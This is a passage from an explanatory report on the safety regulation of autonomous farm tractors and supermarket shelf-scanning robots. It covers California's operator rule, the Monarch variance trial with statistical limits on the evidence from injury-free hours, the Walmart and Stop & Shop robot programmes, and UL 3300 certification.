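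Japan's agriculture ministry first issued safety guidelines for self-driving farm machinery in 2017 and has revised them several times. The guidelines make manufacturers responsible for assessing and reducing risks, and users responsible for supervising the machine and keeping other people out of the field. NARO, the national agricultural research organisation, supports the guidelines by testing actual machines. Besides running the obstacle tests described earlier, it inspects the equipment, checks what happens when communication fails, and runs the machine autonomously in a field of at least 1,000 square metres. The tests assume a supervisor in or beside the field, so a pass is little evidence that a machine is safe to run while its owner is at home. Japanese buyers can still find out whether a particular tractor stopped for a particular obstacle, which they cannot learn from the other two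 codes.

### Should makers certify themselves?

Makers have decent arguments for assessing their own machines. They know the design best, and a fixed test for all farm robots would be too strict for a 13-kilogram scout or too lenient for an 18-tonne tractor. It might also encourage companies to train their detectors to recognise one standard dummy. Liability also gives makers a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking, and the EU's new product liability rules strengthen that reason. They apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly cover software, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was negligent.

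Critics reply that ISO 18497 contains principles but no pass marks, so a claim to follow it is little evidence of how often a robot fails to detect people. California's regulators have declined to rely on the standard. Liability also takes effect only after someone is hurt, and it is a weak signal when accidents are rare. A start-up could sell a poor detector for a decade without being sued, and may have closed by the time a lawsuit arrives.

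This dispute is partly about who does the checking, but the lack of a legal minimum detection rate is arguably the bigger problem. If a maker presents a notified body with a network that finds 99% of people, the examiner has to decide whether that is enough, and another examiner may decide differently. Outside review should still catch careless work, such as a test set without any crouching people. Piovaccari and colleagues would like countries to agree on both test methods and acceptance criteria, which would give makers and notified bodies the same target.

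Regulators will be slow to agree on a single threshold, because the right one depends on the machine's weight and speed and on how many people it meets. It would be easier for makers to publish how many people their detector missed, and how often the robot stopped unnecessarily, under a few standard conditions, with people standing, crouching and lying down, in clear air and in dust. Farmers and insurers could then compare robots before regulators settle on a threshold.

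## California's operator rule and the Monarch tractor trial

California requires a person at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine. Since 2019, its regulators have been asking for evidence about how driverless farm machines behave around people. They have twice refused to relax the rule, mainly because makers had so little safety data, but between the refusals they let a start-up called Monarch Tractor run a field trial. The petitions, evaluations and trial conditions are public, and together they are probably the fullest record of a regulator seeking field data on a farm robot.

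Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, inspects workplaces and enforces workplace safety rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes those rules. When someone petitions the board to change a rule, Cal/OSHA evaluates the request, and the board has six months to decide.

### A rule from the 1970s

Under section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code, any farm machine moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The Cal/OSHA memo *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022) dates the rule's first version to about 1960 and the present wording of that sentence to 1977. The board reviewed the rule in 1985 and kept it. According to Agri-Pulse, a farm-policy news service, the aim was to prevent rollovers and stop people jumping off moving machines.

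The rule has a few exceptions. The operator may ride somewhere other than the cab if controls are within reach. Slow planting machines need only a stop control at the worker's station. The operator of a furrow-guided machine may walk beside it, within 10 feet of the controls, if it moves at 2 miles per hour or less. None of these covers a farmer who supervises a tractor by phone from the edge of the field.

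Federal rules contain no such requirement. A law firm's quick review, Haynes Boone's *Cal-OSHA Regulatory Landscape*, found no other state with a similar limit.

### The makers' first petition

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), which represents over 1,000 firms, asked the board to change the rule to allow driverless farm machines as long as people used them according to the manufacturer's instructions.

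AEM, the petitioner, had argued that the technology was safe to work beside. Cal/OSHA asked it for eight pieces of information, including a sample manual, the places where such machines were already working and any injury data, but AEM supplied none of them. *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019) reports AEM's explanation that the data did not exist and that no working machine yet met ISO 18497, the international farm-robot standard.

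The agency also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, who develops farm robots at the University of California, Davis. He doubted that existing sensors would reliably protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree, and said that avoiding people on foot "is not a solved problem".

Cal/OSHA staff then watched a different kind of detector at a mushroom farm, where a vehicle with a driver had been in a fatal collision with a worker in 2018. The vehicle generates a magnetic field, and a receiver worn by each worker sounds an alarm when the vehicle comes too close. Leaves don't block a magnetic field, so the system could warn hidden pickers that cameras miss, but it wouldn't warn a visitor without a receiver.

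The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) refused the petition that May. Its staff had listed eight topics for an advisory committee to discuss, but the board did not set one up.

### Three tractors in two vineyards

Monarch, founded in 2018, made a 40-horsepower electric tractor that could work with or without a driver. Cal/OSHA began discussing a trial with the company in January 2020 and approved it on 6 August 2021. The approval was a temporary experimental variance, which lets named employers depart from a rule while they test another way of protecting workers.

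The trial had 27 conditions, which restricted it to three tractors, identified by serial number, at Wente Vineyards in Livermore and Crocker & Starr in St Helena. The tractors could do only vineyard jobs such as mowing and spraying, and had to stay off public roads and Wente's slopes. The trial had three stages.

| Stage | Length | Where the operator is | What Monarch needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
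| One | At least 500 hours and one year | On the tractor | No close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents |
| Two | 500 more hours; all four seasons across stages one and two | On site, with live video and a remote stop | No close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents |
| Three | Until the variance ends | On site, with live video | Nothing further, but it reports every six months |

Cal/OSHA let Monarch count 500 hours from before the approval, so the company was able to start stage two in January 2022.

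In that stage, the operator had to check the video at least twice an hour and whenever the tractor reported an obstacle. At the permitted top speed of 5 kilometres per hour, the tractor could travel 2.5 kilometres between half-hourly checks. An operator who checked only that often would almost certainly miss a sudden encounter, and the tractor would not send an alert about a person it failed to detect.

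The tractor had to flash and sound a warning when it detected a person 5 to 10 metres away in its direction of travel. It had to brake when the person was 2 to 5 metres away, and stop completely before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres).

These distances are adequate for a worker who stands still. With a half-second reaction time and the braking assumed earlier for the raspberry robot, the tractor needs 1.7 metres and 1.9 seconds to stop from 5 kilometres per hour. If it starts braking 5 metres from a stationary worker, it stops 3.3 metres away. But a worker walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, which leaves half a metre between them. To keep the 7-foot distance, the tractor would have to brake about twice as hard or start braking at 6.6 metres, where the variance required only a warning.

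The other conditions resemble a farm's safety plan:

- Staff test the detection and stopping systems in the field before each working day, and again after moving to a new site.
- Everyone who enters the field wears a high-visibility vest and has training. Nobody may lie down there or wear headphones, except for work calls.
- Signs stand at every corner and entrance, in the workers' languages, with contact details for someone who can stop the tractor quickly.
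- Monarch reports any injury within 24 hours, investigates close calls, and logs hours, distance, collision-avoidance incidents and upgrades to the detection computer.
- Cal/OSHA may arrive unannounced and interview workers in private.

These conditions sensibly protect people during the experiment, but they also make it easier than ordinary work. For example, Monarch told Cal/OSHA that its system could recognise someone lying on the ground. The trial couldn't test that on workers, and no condition required a test with a dummy.

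### What 590 hours can show

In December 2021, four months into the variance, Monarch petitioned the board to change the rule for everyone. Its proposal would have let any manufacturer certify its own tractors after two stages like those in the trial, and would have added requirements for detection, warning signs, stop buttons and the 7-foot distance. Monarch Tractor argued in *Petition 596* (2021) that driverless work would protect people from rollovers and pesticides, and that it was easy to standardise because tractors move slowly, in straight lines and in fixed places.

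Monarch's evidence was 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Cal/OSHA replied that the data set was "still too small" to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator.

The arithmetic supports Cal/OSHA. Suppose that a tractor injures people at an average rate of λ per hour, and that injuries occur independently. The probability of no injuries in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

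e^(−590λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/590 ≈ 3/590 ≈ 0.005 per hour.

That is one injury every 197 hours, or about every five weeks of full-time work. The true rate may well be far lower. But a tractor with that injury rate would complete 590 hours without an injury about one time in 20, so the data can't rule the rate out with more than 95% confidence.

The same rule of thumb, three divided by the number of hours, gives the other rows of this table.

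| Injury-free hours | Highest plausible injury rate |
|---|---|
| 590 (Monarch's petition) | One per 197 hours |
| 1,000 (stages one and two together) | One per 333 hours |
| 30,000 (three tractors, full time for five years) | One per 10,000 hours |
| 180,000 | One per 60,000 hours |
| 3 million | One per million hours |

For comparison, the British estimate of 3,300 non-fatal injuries a year per 100,000 farm workers is about one per 60,000 hours, if each person works 2,000 hours a year. That covers injuries of every kind, so a tractor that injured people at the same rate would hardly be safe. But to show that its tractor was no worse than that, Monarch would have needed 180,000 injury-free hours, which would take three tractors 30 years. Showing a rate no higher than one injury per million hours would take them 500 years.

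Cal/OSHA was therefore right that the data set was too small, but its own trial would also have produced too little data. If Monarch had completed both 500-hour stages without an injury, the result would still have been compatible with an average of one injury every 333 hours. Monarch's proposed rule had the same flaw, since it would have let makers certify themselves on about as little evidence.

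Most of the 590 hours also seem to come from stage one, when a trained person sat on the tractor and could brake, so a clean record from those hours reflects the safety of the tractor and its operator together.

### Counting people instead of hours

The 40,498 detections look more useful, because a tractor can hurt a bystander only when it encounters one. If each detection were a separate encounter that the tractor handled correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one encounter in 13,500. That would be impressive evidence from the same few months of work.

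The count leaves out anyone the tractor missed. What counts as one detection is also unclear. The average of 69 detections an hour could reflect many people in the vineyard or repeated detections of one employee walking behind the tractor.

A better-designed stage one could have settled much of this. If the tractor had encountered ten people an hour, and somebody had counted them with a separate camera, 500 hours would have yielded 5,000 people, enough to rule out a miss rate above about one in 1,700. The operator on board could have prevented most collisions during those hours. The 5,000 would also have needed to include people who were crouching or partly hidden.

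### The empty test field

On 17 February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff visited to check compliance and found that workers had been moved out of the field where the tractors were running. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to find out whether the tractor could avoid workers.

Hours in an empty field don't count towards a claim about safety around people, because even a tractor with no cameras would injure nobody there. If people were near Monarch's tractors in only 59 of the 590 hours, the relevant calculation is 3/59, and the data can't rule out one injury for every 20 hours spent near people.

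One visit can't show how often the field was empty, and the detections suggest that somebody was around at least some of the time, perhaps Monarch's own staff. But in 2024 Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, dismissed the whole trial because no workers had been in the fields when the tractors operated, Agri-Pulse reported.

The conditions gave Monarch a reason to keep people away. A single close call would have stopped the company from moving to the next stage, and the surest way to avoid one was to have nobody in the field. Any vineyard manager would also hesitate to send a crew in beside an experimental tractor. A regulator that wants to learn from close calls probably shouldn't block a company from advancing because it had one. It could instead require the company to report close calls, fix the cause and repeat the test.

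### Refused by one vote

The board's staff disagreed with Cal/OSHA about the petition. In *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, Kernazitskas (2022) found it unclear whether someone watching a tractor on a laptop counts as an operator at the controls, and recommended an advisory committee that could set benchmarks for detecting people. Kernazitskas also noted that in jobs such as spraying, where the driver is often the only person present, removing the driver eliminates the exposure. Cal/OSHA considered the rule clear and wanted the trial to finish first.

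The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board sided with Cal/OSHA in a four-to-three vote on 16 June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). The board called rulemaking premature and told its staff to follow the trial's progress.

By then, Monarch was reporting more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call, which lowers the highest plausible rate to one injury per 433 hours. Several board members objected mainly to the source of the data. Neither vineyard had a union, and the board's chair, David Thomas, a construction union leader, said that workers who could lose their jobs at an employer's whim are "not going to say anything" (Agri-Pulse). This is a political point, but it is also a sound objection to the data, because a close call is easier to hide than an injury and is recorded only if somebody reports it.

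Farm groups replied that a driver who isn't on the tractor can't be crushed by it. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called autonomy "the ultimate engineering control". Chris Laszcz-Davis, a management representative on the board, argued that the technology would spread anyway and that regulators would learn more by engaging with it.

Vougioukas, whose doubts had helped defeat the first petition, now supported an advisory committee and said that farms needed the tractors urgently. Vougioukas argued that some accidents would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in varied conditions. By that reasoning, a trial of three tractors at two sites was too small, and it also lacked clear criteria for moving to wider use. The argument is persuasive about rare accidents, but it also means that some workers would be the first to encounter them.

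### Empty fields and small machines

Cal/OSHA softened its position in August 2024 with a memo confirming that farmers may use driverless machines where no employees are in danger from them. An empty field isn't a place of employment, so the agency has no jurisdiction there. Rice Farming reported that this cleared the way for machines such as the GUSS orchard sprayer, which already worked without crews nearby because of the chemicals it sprays. One person in a pickup truck can watch up to eight sprayers on a laptop.

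This is a reasonable place to start, since it removes drivers from some of the most unpleasant jobs. But the field has to stay empty. If an irrigation worker comes in to check a valve, the field becomes a workplace again, and the worker's safety depends on the tractor's ability to detect people, which the Monarch trial did not establish. It is also unconfirmed whether the memo covers night work like the Bonterra pilot.

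For work among people, Lee suggested starting with machines under 500 pounds (227 kilograms) and 20 horsepower that move no faster than 2 miles per hour. At those limits, a robot has about 90 joules of kinetic energy, less than the raspberry robot. Monarch's tractor had twice the suggested horsepower limit, and the 900-pound Thorvald is too heavy. TerraSentia would qualify if it drove slightly slower than in its latest tests.

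The board's new chair, Joseph Alioto, worried that these limits covered so few machines that a committee studying them would achieve little. The trade newsletter *Cal-OSHA Reporter*'s *Flash Report* judged the conditions likely to be impossible to meet. Berg defended them as a start with the safest technology, and warned that, apart from collisions, a robot that sets the pace of work could push people to work faster, with more heat illness and strain injuries.

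### The committee and its four options

In November 2024, California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee on autonomous tractors. The committee's goals included making a plan for data collection, according to the board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Its 26 members came from farm groups, manufacturers, unions, farmworker organisations, state agencies and universities, and met three times between March and August 2025.

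According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous/Driverless Ag Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), staff asked committee members to use only nationally recognised statistics, peer-reviewed publications or data validated by a third party. A company's own log of injury-free hours would not qualify. The committee found almost no injury data on driverless tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors.

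The staff presented four options to the board in November 2025. The table combines Agri-Pulse's account of them with the main objections.

| Option | What would happen | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, low-powered, slow robots could work among people | Excludes nearly all tractors |
| Staged testing | A safety driver or nearby observer would be present during tests | Could take many years |
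| Approval in advance | Cal/OSHA would review every autonomous machine before commercial use, and companies would report accidents and near misses | Could overwhelm the agency and bankrupt start-ups |
| No new rule | Companies would continue to apply for variances | Slow, and only Monarch had obtained one |

The staff recommended requiring advance approval for machines used around workers, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California's Ag Workforce of the Future*. Farm groups and investors disliked this. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers expected hundreds of applications. Connie Bowen, a farm technology investor, said that start-ups raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Karen Carte of Agtonomy, which makes tractors driverless, preferred the fourth option, although Agtonomy had applied for a variance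 that January. Little complained that the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already work without a rider.

Unions wanted more evidence before the board relaxed the operator rule. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation had told the board a year earlier that nobody knew whether the machines were safe beyond what "self-reported data from the industry" showed. Jassy Grewal, of a food workers' union, argued in Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* that a tractor needs a safety operator on board because a sensor may fail or a remote supervisor may need the bathroom. Her second example is a good one, because a supervisor who steps away from eight machines for five minutes leaves all of them unwatched.

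The board chose none of the options. Alioto described the report as purely informational and promised more public input. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) presents the outcome as a victory in which the board sent the committee back to find a faster solution.

### What happened to Monarch

The day before that meeting, Monarch laid off most of its remaining local workforce. The Mendocino Voice found that the company filed state notices covering 97 workers in Livermore on 19 November 2025. Dallas Innovates' *Doubling Down on Autonomy, Caterpillar Acquires Self-Driving Electric Tractor Co. Monarch* reports that Monarch had raised about $251 million and had been worth more than $500 million in 2024. The company told employees that it would switch to licensing its software to other manufacturers.

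Three dealers were also suing Monarch. Burks Tractor, in Idaho, had paid more than $750,000 for ten tractors and alleged that Monarch's sales team eventually admitted the tractors had limited autonomy and couldn't drive themselves indoors. Two dealers in Washington made similar claims that December. Monarch denied all the allegations, but its lawyers withdrew in early 2026 because they doubted the company could pay them, Pleasanton Weekly (2026) reported.

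Patrick O'Connor, a winemaker who had tested the tractor for three years, was just as critical. In Farm Equipment's *Monarch Tractor Shuts the Doors*, he calls it dangerous in self-driving mode, recalls it hitting vines and says it was "never to a point where you could be driverless".

Monarch left its headquarters in April 2026, and the construction machinery maker Caterpillar bought the company that month (Equipment Finance News, *Caterpillar acquires self-driving electric tractor startup*, 2026). Caterpillar sold its farm tractor brand in 2002, so it will probably use Monarch's software in construction equipment, according to Equipment World's *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*.

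The lawsuits raise the question of what Monarch counted as an autonomous hour, which an outside observer could have answered at the time. They don't prove that the trial data were flawed, because the dealers bought later tractors, and a tractor that can't drive in a barn may still be able to drive along a vineyard row. The company's collapse left the board without the trial it had been waiting for. Cal/OSHA said the variance remained in force "at least for the time being", but under its terms it was due to end on 6 August 2026 unless the agency extended it.

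### Does the rule block its own evidence?

Miiller argues that the process was bound to reach an impasse. Unions wanted data from Californian farms, and that data "cannot be collected under existing law", because the law forbids the unsupervised work that would produce it.

He is partly right. Nobody can observe how a driverless tractor behaves among workers if an operator has to be there. The variance procedure allows exceptions, but it took Monarch 19 months, and few companies can wait that long. Yet the most urgent question is how often the machine fails to detect people, and researchers can study that with someone in the seat, ready to brake. The rule allows makers to collect this evidence, and they could have brought the board much more of it.

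At the committee's first meeting, John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that knowing how many hours a machine ran without an incident doesn't explain how it avoided one (Agri-Pulse). Shutske and other safety experts want machines to carry a black box that records near misses. They also want design standards, virtual boundaries, rules for notifying workers, and a performance review of any model that will work near people.

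Near misses are useful because they happen more often than injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 near misses for every injury. A tractor that injures someone once in a million hours would then have a near miss every 10,000 hours, so 30,000 hours without a near miss would support the same claim as three million hours without an injury. This works only if the assumed ratio is roughly right for robots, and nobody knows the real ratio yet. The recorder must also capture near misses that the detector doesn't, or the count will have the same flaw as Monarch's.

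Collecting evidence in other states would avoid California's rule. Shutske thought the main obstacle was whether people would trust that evidence. Its relevance to California seems at least as big a problem, because driverless tractors in the Midwest mostly work in empty fields, while Californian crews walk beside tractors to harvest lettuce and broccoli. AEM's example of driverless mining trucks, which have driven more than nine million miles, has the same problem of relevance. John Deere's Igino Cafiero suggested using simulation to fill gaps in the evidence. Simulations can at least include people who step out from behind a trailer.

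Manufacturers may also be unwilling to share their data. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025), a report on a workshop that Shutske helped lead, lists intellectual property among the obstacles to safety research. A state scientist on the committee warned that agencies lack the staff to review so much data, which might be obsolete by the time they finished.

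A third option is to issue permits in stages. California already does this for driverless cars, which begin with a safety driver and later run without one. Light vehicles must complete at least 50,000 miles of tests, according to La Nación's *Nuevas reglas en California*, and must keep the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. The recording rule would suit tractors well, but the mileage requirement would not, because a tractor limited to 3.1 miles per hour would need about 16,000 hours to meet it. AEM fears that a process copied from the one for cars could take close to a decade. A permit based on encounters with people would be quicker and more informative. The tractor would complete a few thousand encounters with a safety operator on board, then a few thousand more with the operator at the edge of the field.

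### The rule in late 2026

Little has happened since the board's November 2025 meeting. The Mendocino Voice found that the committee had not met since August 2025 and that none of the board's agendas from January to August 2026 included autonomous farm equipment. The board had issued no formal notice of a rule change as of the end of August 2026. Cal/OSHA has been evaluating variances for two other companies.

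On 17 September 2026, the board approved new first-aid rules ten months after issuing formal notice of them (Mondaq's *Practical Implications Of California’s Proposed Revisions To Emergency Medical Services* (2026)). At that pace, section 3441(b) would not change before the summer of 2027, even if the board had issued notice of a revision that same day.

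## Shelf-scanning robots in supermarkets

California's operator rule covers only farm machinery. In Los Angeles, a six-foot robot called Tally drives among customers in Ralphs supermarkets without an operator, photographing the shelves to find missing and misplaced products. The Los Angeles Times' *AI robots are roaming L.A. grocery store aisles* reports that its maker, Simbe Robotics, has contracts for more than 3,000 of the robots worldwide. Kroger, which owns Ralphs, uses hundreds of them, and one store manager posted that the company deployed its 500th in August. Fewer than 3,000 may be in use worldwide, because robots can be contracted before they are delivered.

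Some retailers are still testing Simbe's Tally robot. Fortune (2024) reported that Simbe had 29 retail brands as customers, some of them only running pilots, although the Midwestern chain Schnucks already had the robot in every store. Tesco has been testing it in one British shop, according to interez.sk's *Tesco skúša prelomovú novinku. Do predajní nasadzuje robotov a rozvíja umelú inteligenciu*.

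The other well-known aisle robot in American supermarkets is Marty, a grey pillar with googly eyes that Badger Technologies makes for Stop & Shop and its sister chains. Marty first looked for spills and litter on the floor. Insurance Journal reported in 2019 that it was going into nearly 500 shops. It now checks shelves too. The Acton Exchange, a local paper in Massachusetts, says it scans the nearest barcode and messages the office when a shelf looks empty or untidy.

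### Finding the way around a shop

According to Simbe, somebody drives Tally around the shop on the first day to make a map, shows it where the charging dock is and sets the times of its rounds. The documentation of ROS, free software that many robots run on, lists lidar, depth cameras, ordinary cameras and sonar among Tally's sensors. Tally uses parts of the standard ROS navigation software.

A shelf-scanning robot's navigation software typically stores its map as a grid of small squares, each marked free, occupied or unknown. As the robot drives, it estimates its position by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip. An error of 2% over a 20-metre aisle would put the estimate off by 40 centimetres. The software therefore compares each lidar scan with the map and shifts the estimated position until the two match. Along a straight run of shelving, this gives an accurate distance from the shelves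 but a poor estimate of how far along the aisle the robot is, until the end of the aisle comes into range.

Shelving rarely moves, so navigating a supermarket is much easier than finding a path between maize plants. Displays do move, but the software can treat an unexpected stack of soft drinks as a temporary obstacle and plan a way round it. Tally's lidar measures in one horizontal plane, so it can miss objects above or below that height. Depth cameras help detect those objects, and sonar helps detect glass freezer doors, which lidar may also miss.

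The robot has to drive close to a shelf to scan it. According to The Robot Report, the previous model, Tally 3.0, can read shelf labels from up to 30 inches (76 centimetres) away and scan a whole shop up to three times a day before returning to its dock. Scanning at this range puts the robot where shoppers stand, so it can't avoid them by keeping to the middle of the aisle.

### Stopping for shoppers

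Tally pauses or takes another route when someone is in its way, as Simbe (2026) describes in announcing the robot's arrival at a Nebraska grocer. Pausing is simpler, but a robot that waits for every browsing shopper may not finish its round. If it takes another route, it leaves a stretch of shelf to scan later and moves into the path of other shoppers' trolleys.

One program on the kiwifruit robot halted for any object that came too close, which was awkward among weeds and hanging branches. A supermarket floor has neither, and a needless stop delays a scanning robot by only a few seconds. Developers can therefore make the robot stop for almost anything, without it first having to identify an obstacle as a person. People outside the sensors' view, such as a toddler sitting against a shelf, are harder to deal with.

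Simbe gives Tally's speed as less than a third of walking pace, which is at most half a metre per second if walking pace is 1.5 metres per second. The raspberry robot in the earlier examples stopped within 38 centimetres at half a metre per second. If a shelf-scanning robot weighs 50 kilograms, it would have about 6 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, slightly less than the small TerraSentia crop robot has at one metre per second. A collision with the shelf-scanning robot would probably bruise an adult at worst, though it could knock over a small child or a frail person.

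A tall robot could also topple. If the same 50-kilogram robot has a base 40 centimetres wide and someone pushes it sideways at a height of 1.5 metres, it begins to tip at a force of

50 × 9.8 × 0.2 / 1.5 ≈ 65 newtons,

which is about the effort of lifting a full shopping basket. Simbe calls Tally "tip-proof" because of its low centre of gravity. A low centre lets a robot lean further before it falls, but it doesn't change the force needed to start the tilt, which depends on weight, base width and the height of the push. So a careful tester would try leaning on the robot as well as walking in front of it.

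### Marty and the fallen price tag

Marty usually stops because it has detected something on the floor, as it is designed to do. A person in a remote control centre looks at the picture before the loudspeaker announces a hazard. The robot then waits until an employee clears the floor and presses a button. In 2019, a reporter in a Massachusetts shop saw it stop for a price tag and a tiny sprig of herbs.

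About a year after the launch, Stop & Shop said that each robot found nearly 40 spills or other possible hazards a day, according to Grocery Dive. If an employee spent three minutes on each, clearing them would take a shop about two hours of work a day. That work could be worthwhile, since someone can slip on even a sprig of herbs. But the number of hazards found doesn't measure how many falls the robot prevents. To estimate that, Stop & Shop would have to compare customers' accidents before and after Marty arrived, or between shops with and without it, and it has published no such comparison.

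Waiting beside a spill also makes the robot an obstacle. Nancy Owens, who shops from a motorised cart, told WBUR's *Cleanup On Aisle 9* that Marty got in her way and that she tried to avoid it. A protective stop prevents the robot from hitting someone, but a six-foot robot standing still can be a nuisance to a customer who needs the full width of the aisle.

### Why Walmart gave up its robots

Walmart had the largest early fleet. From 2017, it used six-foot robots from Bossa Nova Robotics, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, to check its shelves. In January 2020, Walmart planned to expand their use from 500 shops to 1,000, but by November it had ended the contract.

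NACS's *Walmart Ditches Robots in Favor of People* (2020), from a convenience-store trade association, summarises the Wall Street Journal's explanation for Walmart's decision. During the pandemic, far more employees were walking the aisles to collect online orders, and Walmart decided that they could monitor the shelves as well. John Furner, who ran Walmart's American business, was also uneasy about how shoppers would react. Bossa Nova had already tried to make the robot look friendly. Fortune (2018) reports that the company's designers used a small screen and lights to draw attention away from the sensor tower, and that none of the customers they asked had noticed the robot was two metres tall.

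Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robots were unsafe or failed at the task. Sarjoun Skaff, Bossa Nova's technology chief, told The Robot Report that the hardware and autonomy had "excelled" in more than 500 difficult shops. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Walmart's objection was also about value. *Walmart scraps robotics plan* (Slav, 2020) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage saying the company had found that people could help get similar results. Progressive Grocer's *Walmart Drops Robotics Contract* quotes Walmart as calling the robots "one idea we tried in roughly 500 stores".

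A working robot can stop being worth its cost if employees notice most of the same gaps on the shelves. In an invented example, a robot costs $50 a day and finds 100 gaps, and filling each one promptly earns the shop $1. If no one else would notice the gaps, the robot earns $100 a day, twice its cost. If employees already in the aisles notice 70 of them, the robot adds only the other 30 and loses $20 a day.

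Simbe's chief executive, Brad Bogolea, told Fortune in 2024 that the company saves retailers four to six times the cost of its service. How convincing this is depends on what employees would have found without the robot. In *Walmart drops Bossa Nova inventory program, highlighting retail robotics challenges*, Mirza (2020) thought Walmart's decision made sense only in the short term, because the surge in online orders would fade. Mirza had helped plan robotic data collection for shops, so he had a stake in the argument, but Kroger's purchases six years later suggest he was partly right.

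Accuracy figures need similar care because even a small error rate can produce many false alerts. The maker put Tally 3.0's recognition accuracy at nearly 99%. If a shop stocks 30,000 products, 2% are missing, and a robot correctly judges 99% of both full and empty positions, it will report 594 of the 600 real gaps and 294 gaps that don't exist. About a third of its alerts would be wrong, and employees who keep walking to full shelves may start to ignore them.

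The closest thing to a retailer's own result comes from Albert, a Czech chain that set a 90% accuracy target for a trial of another company's scanning robots. Brain Corp (2026), which supplies the robots' software, reports accuracy in the high 90s. The announcement includes praise from Albert's staff, but it is a seller's press release and gives no count of false alerts.

### What UL 3300 covers

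UL 3300, the American and Canadian safety standard for what it calls service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, does not cover accuracy or profit. The safety-testing company UL (2020) issued the first version as an outline in August 2020, and its nonprofit affiliate then developed it into a full standard with outside participants. *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) records that two staff members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for consumer goods, attended a task group that went through a list of robots and decided which to include. The standard is voluntary, so a shop may use a robot that no laboratory has tested against it.

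According to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), the current edition covers commercial robots that can keep working without help from a trained person. The strawberry researchers at Lincoln found that training people on a farm could matter as much as detecting them. A supermarket can't train its customers, so the maker has to rely on the robot's speed, detection, warnings and shape.

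The standard excludes industrial robots, toys, machines that carry people, and commercial floor cleaners. Floor cleaners are among the most common robots in shops and have their own standard. The standard also excludes robots for food establishments unless they hand food to the customer, which is puzzling because the American food code counts markets as food establishments. The committee presumably had kitchen robots in mind, and UL evidently doesn't read the clause as excluding shelf scanners.

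A laboratory near Seoul opened in August 2025 to test service robots against UL 3300. I-Connect007's *UL Solutions Opens First Commercial and Service Robot Testing Laboratory* (2025) gives some of the standard's requirements. A robot must have a speed limit and object detection suited to its size, and must use sound and light to signal its presence and where it is going. Testers also consider vulnerable people and "external manipulation", which would include a teenager pushing the robot or covering its sensors.

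The work can start well before the robot is finished. UL Solutions' *Consumer and Commercial Robots* describes a preliminary investigation at the design stage, followed by evaluation of the product, its control systems and its electromagnetic compatibility (whether it works properly near other electrical equipment). Finding a fault on a drawing is much cheaper than finding it in a finished robot. However, the same company is then paid both to advise the maker and to judge the result, as is common in product testing.

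### Tally's certificate

Simbe (2026) announced on 4 March 2026 that Tally had passed more than 40 tests and gained UL 3300 certification. Simbe groups the tests into five areas, and the table adds an example of what could go wrong in each.

| Area | Example of a danger in a shop |
|---|---|
| Moving around people | The robot doesn't stop for a child on the floor |
| Control systems | A broken sensor leaves the robot unable to stop |
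| Mechanical parts and charging | A wheel or the dock traps someone's fingers |
| Stability on shop floors | The robot topples when a customer leans on it |
| Electricity, battery and interference | The battery catches fire |

Simbe's *Retail Robots in Public Spaces* explains that the laboratory evaluates the robot and its dock as one product. This is sensible because a battery and a charger that each pass testing separately might still overheat when used together.

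Simbe reports that the testers verified control system functions "across multiple safety classes" using methods aligned with ISO 13849-1, the machine safety standard that the kiwifruit team used. It doesn't publish the performance level of the function that stops the robot for people. A slow, light robot would probably need only level b or c on the kiwifruit team's risk graph, or level d or e if the assessors thought it could fall on a toddler.

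The difference between levels b and d would be noticeable across a large fleet. A fleet of 3,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would run for 12 million hours annually. Level b allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours, or 120 a year for the fleet, while level d allows fewer than 12 a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because the robots are slow and a person would also have to be in the way.

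UL Solutions (2026) called this its first certification of a robot for public places. But LG (2022) had already announced that its ServeBot, which carries food and goods in restaurants, hotels and shops, was the first commercial service robot with UL 3300 certification, and quoted a UL director welcoming it. Neither company explains the conflict, but UL Solutions may count only certificates under the full standard, since LG's predates the current edition.

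Both 2026 announcements also mention that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has added UL 3300 to its list of appropriate test standards. The notice of 31 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) is narrower than the publicity suggests. OSHA recognised UL as competent to test to the standard after reviewing documents, without visiting a laboratory, and received no public comments. The recognition applies only to equipment that OSHA already requires an outside laboratory to certify. OSHA didn't examine Tally, and its rules protect employees, not customers.

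### After the laboratory

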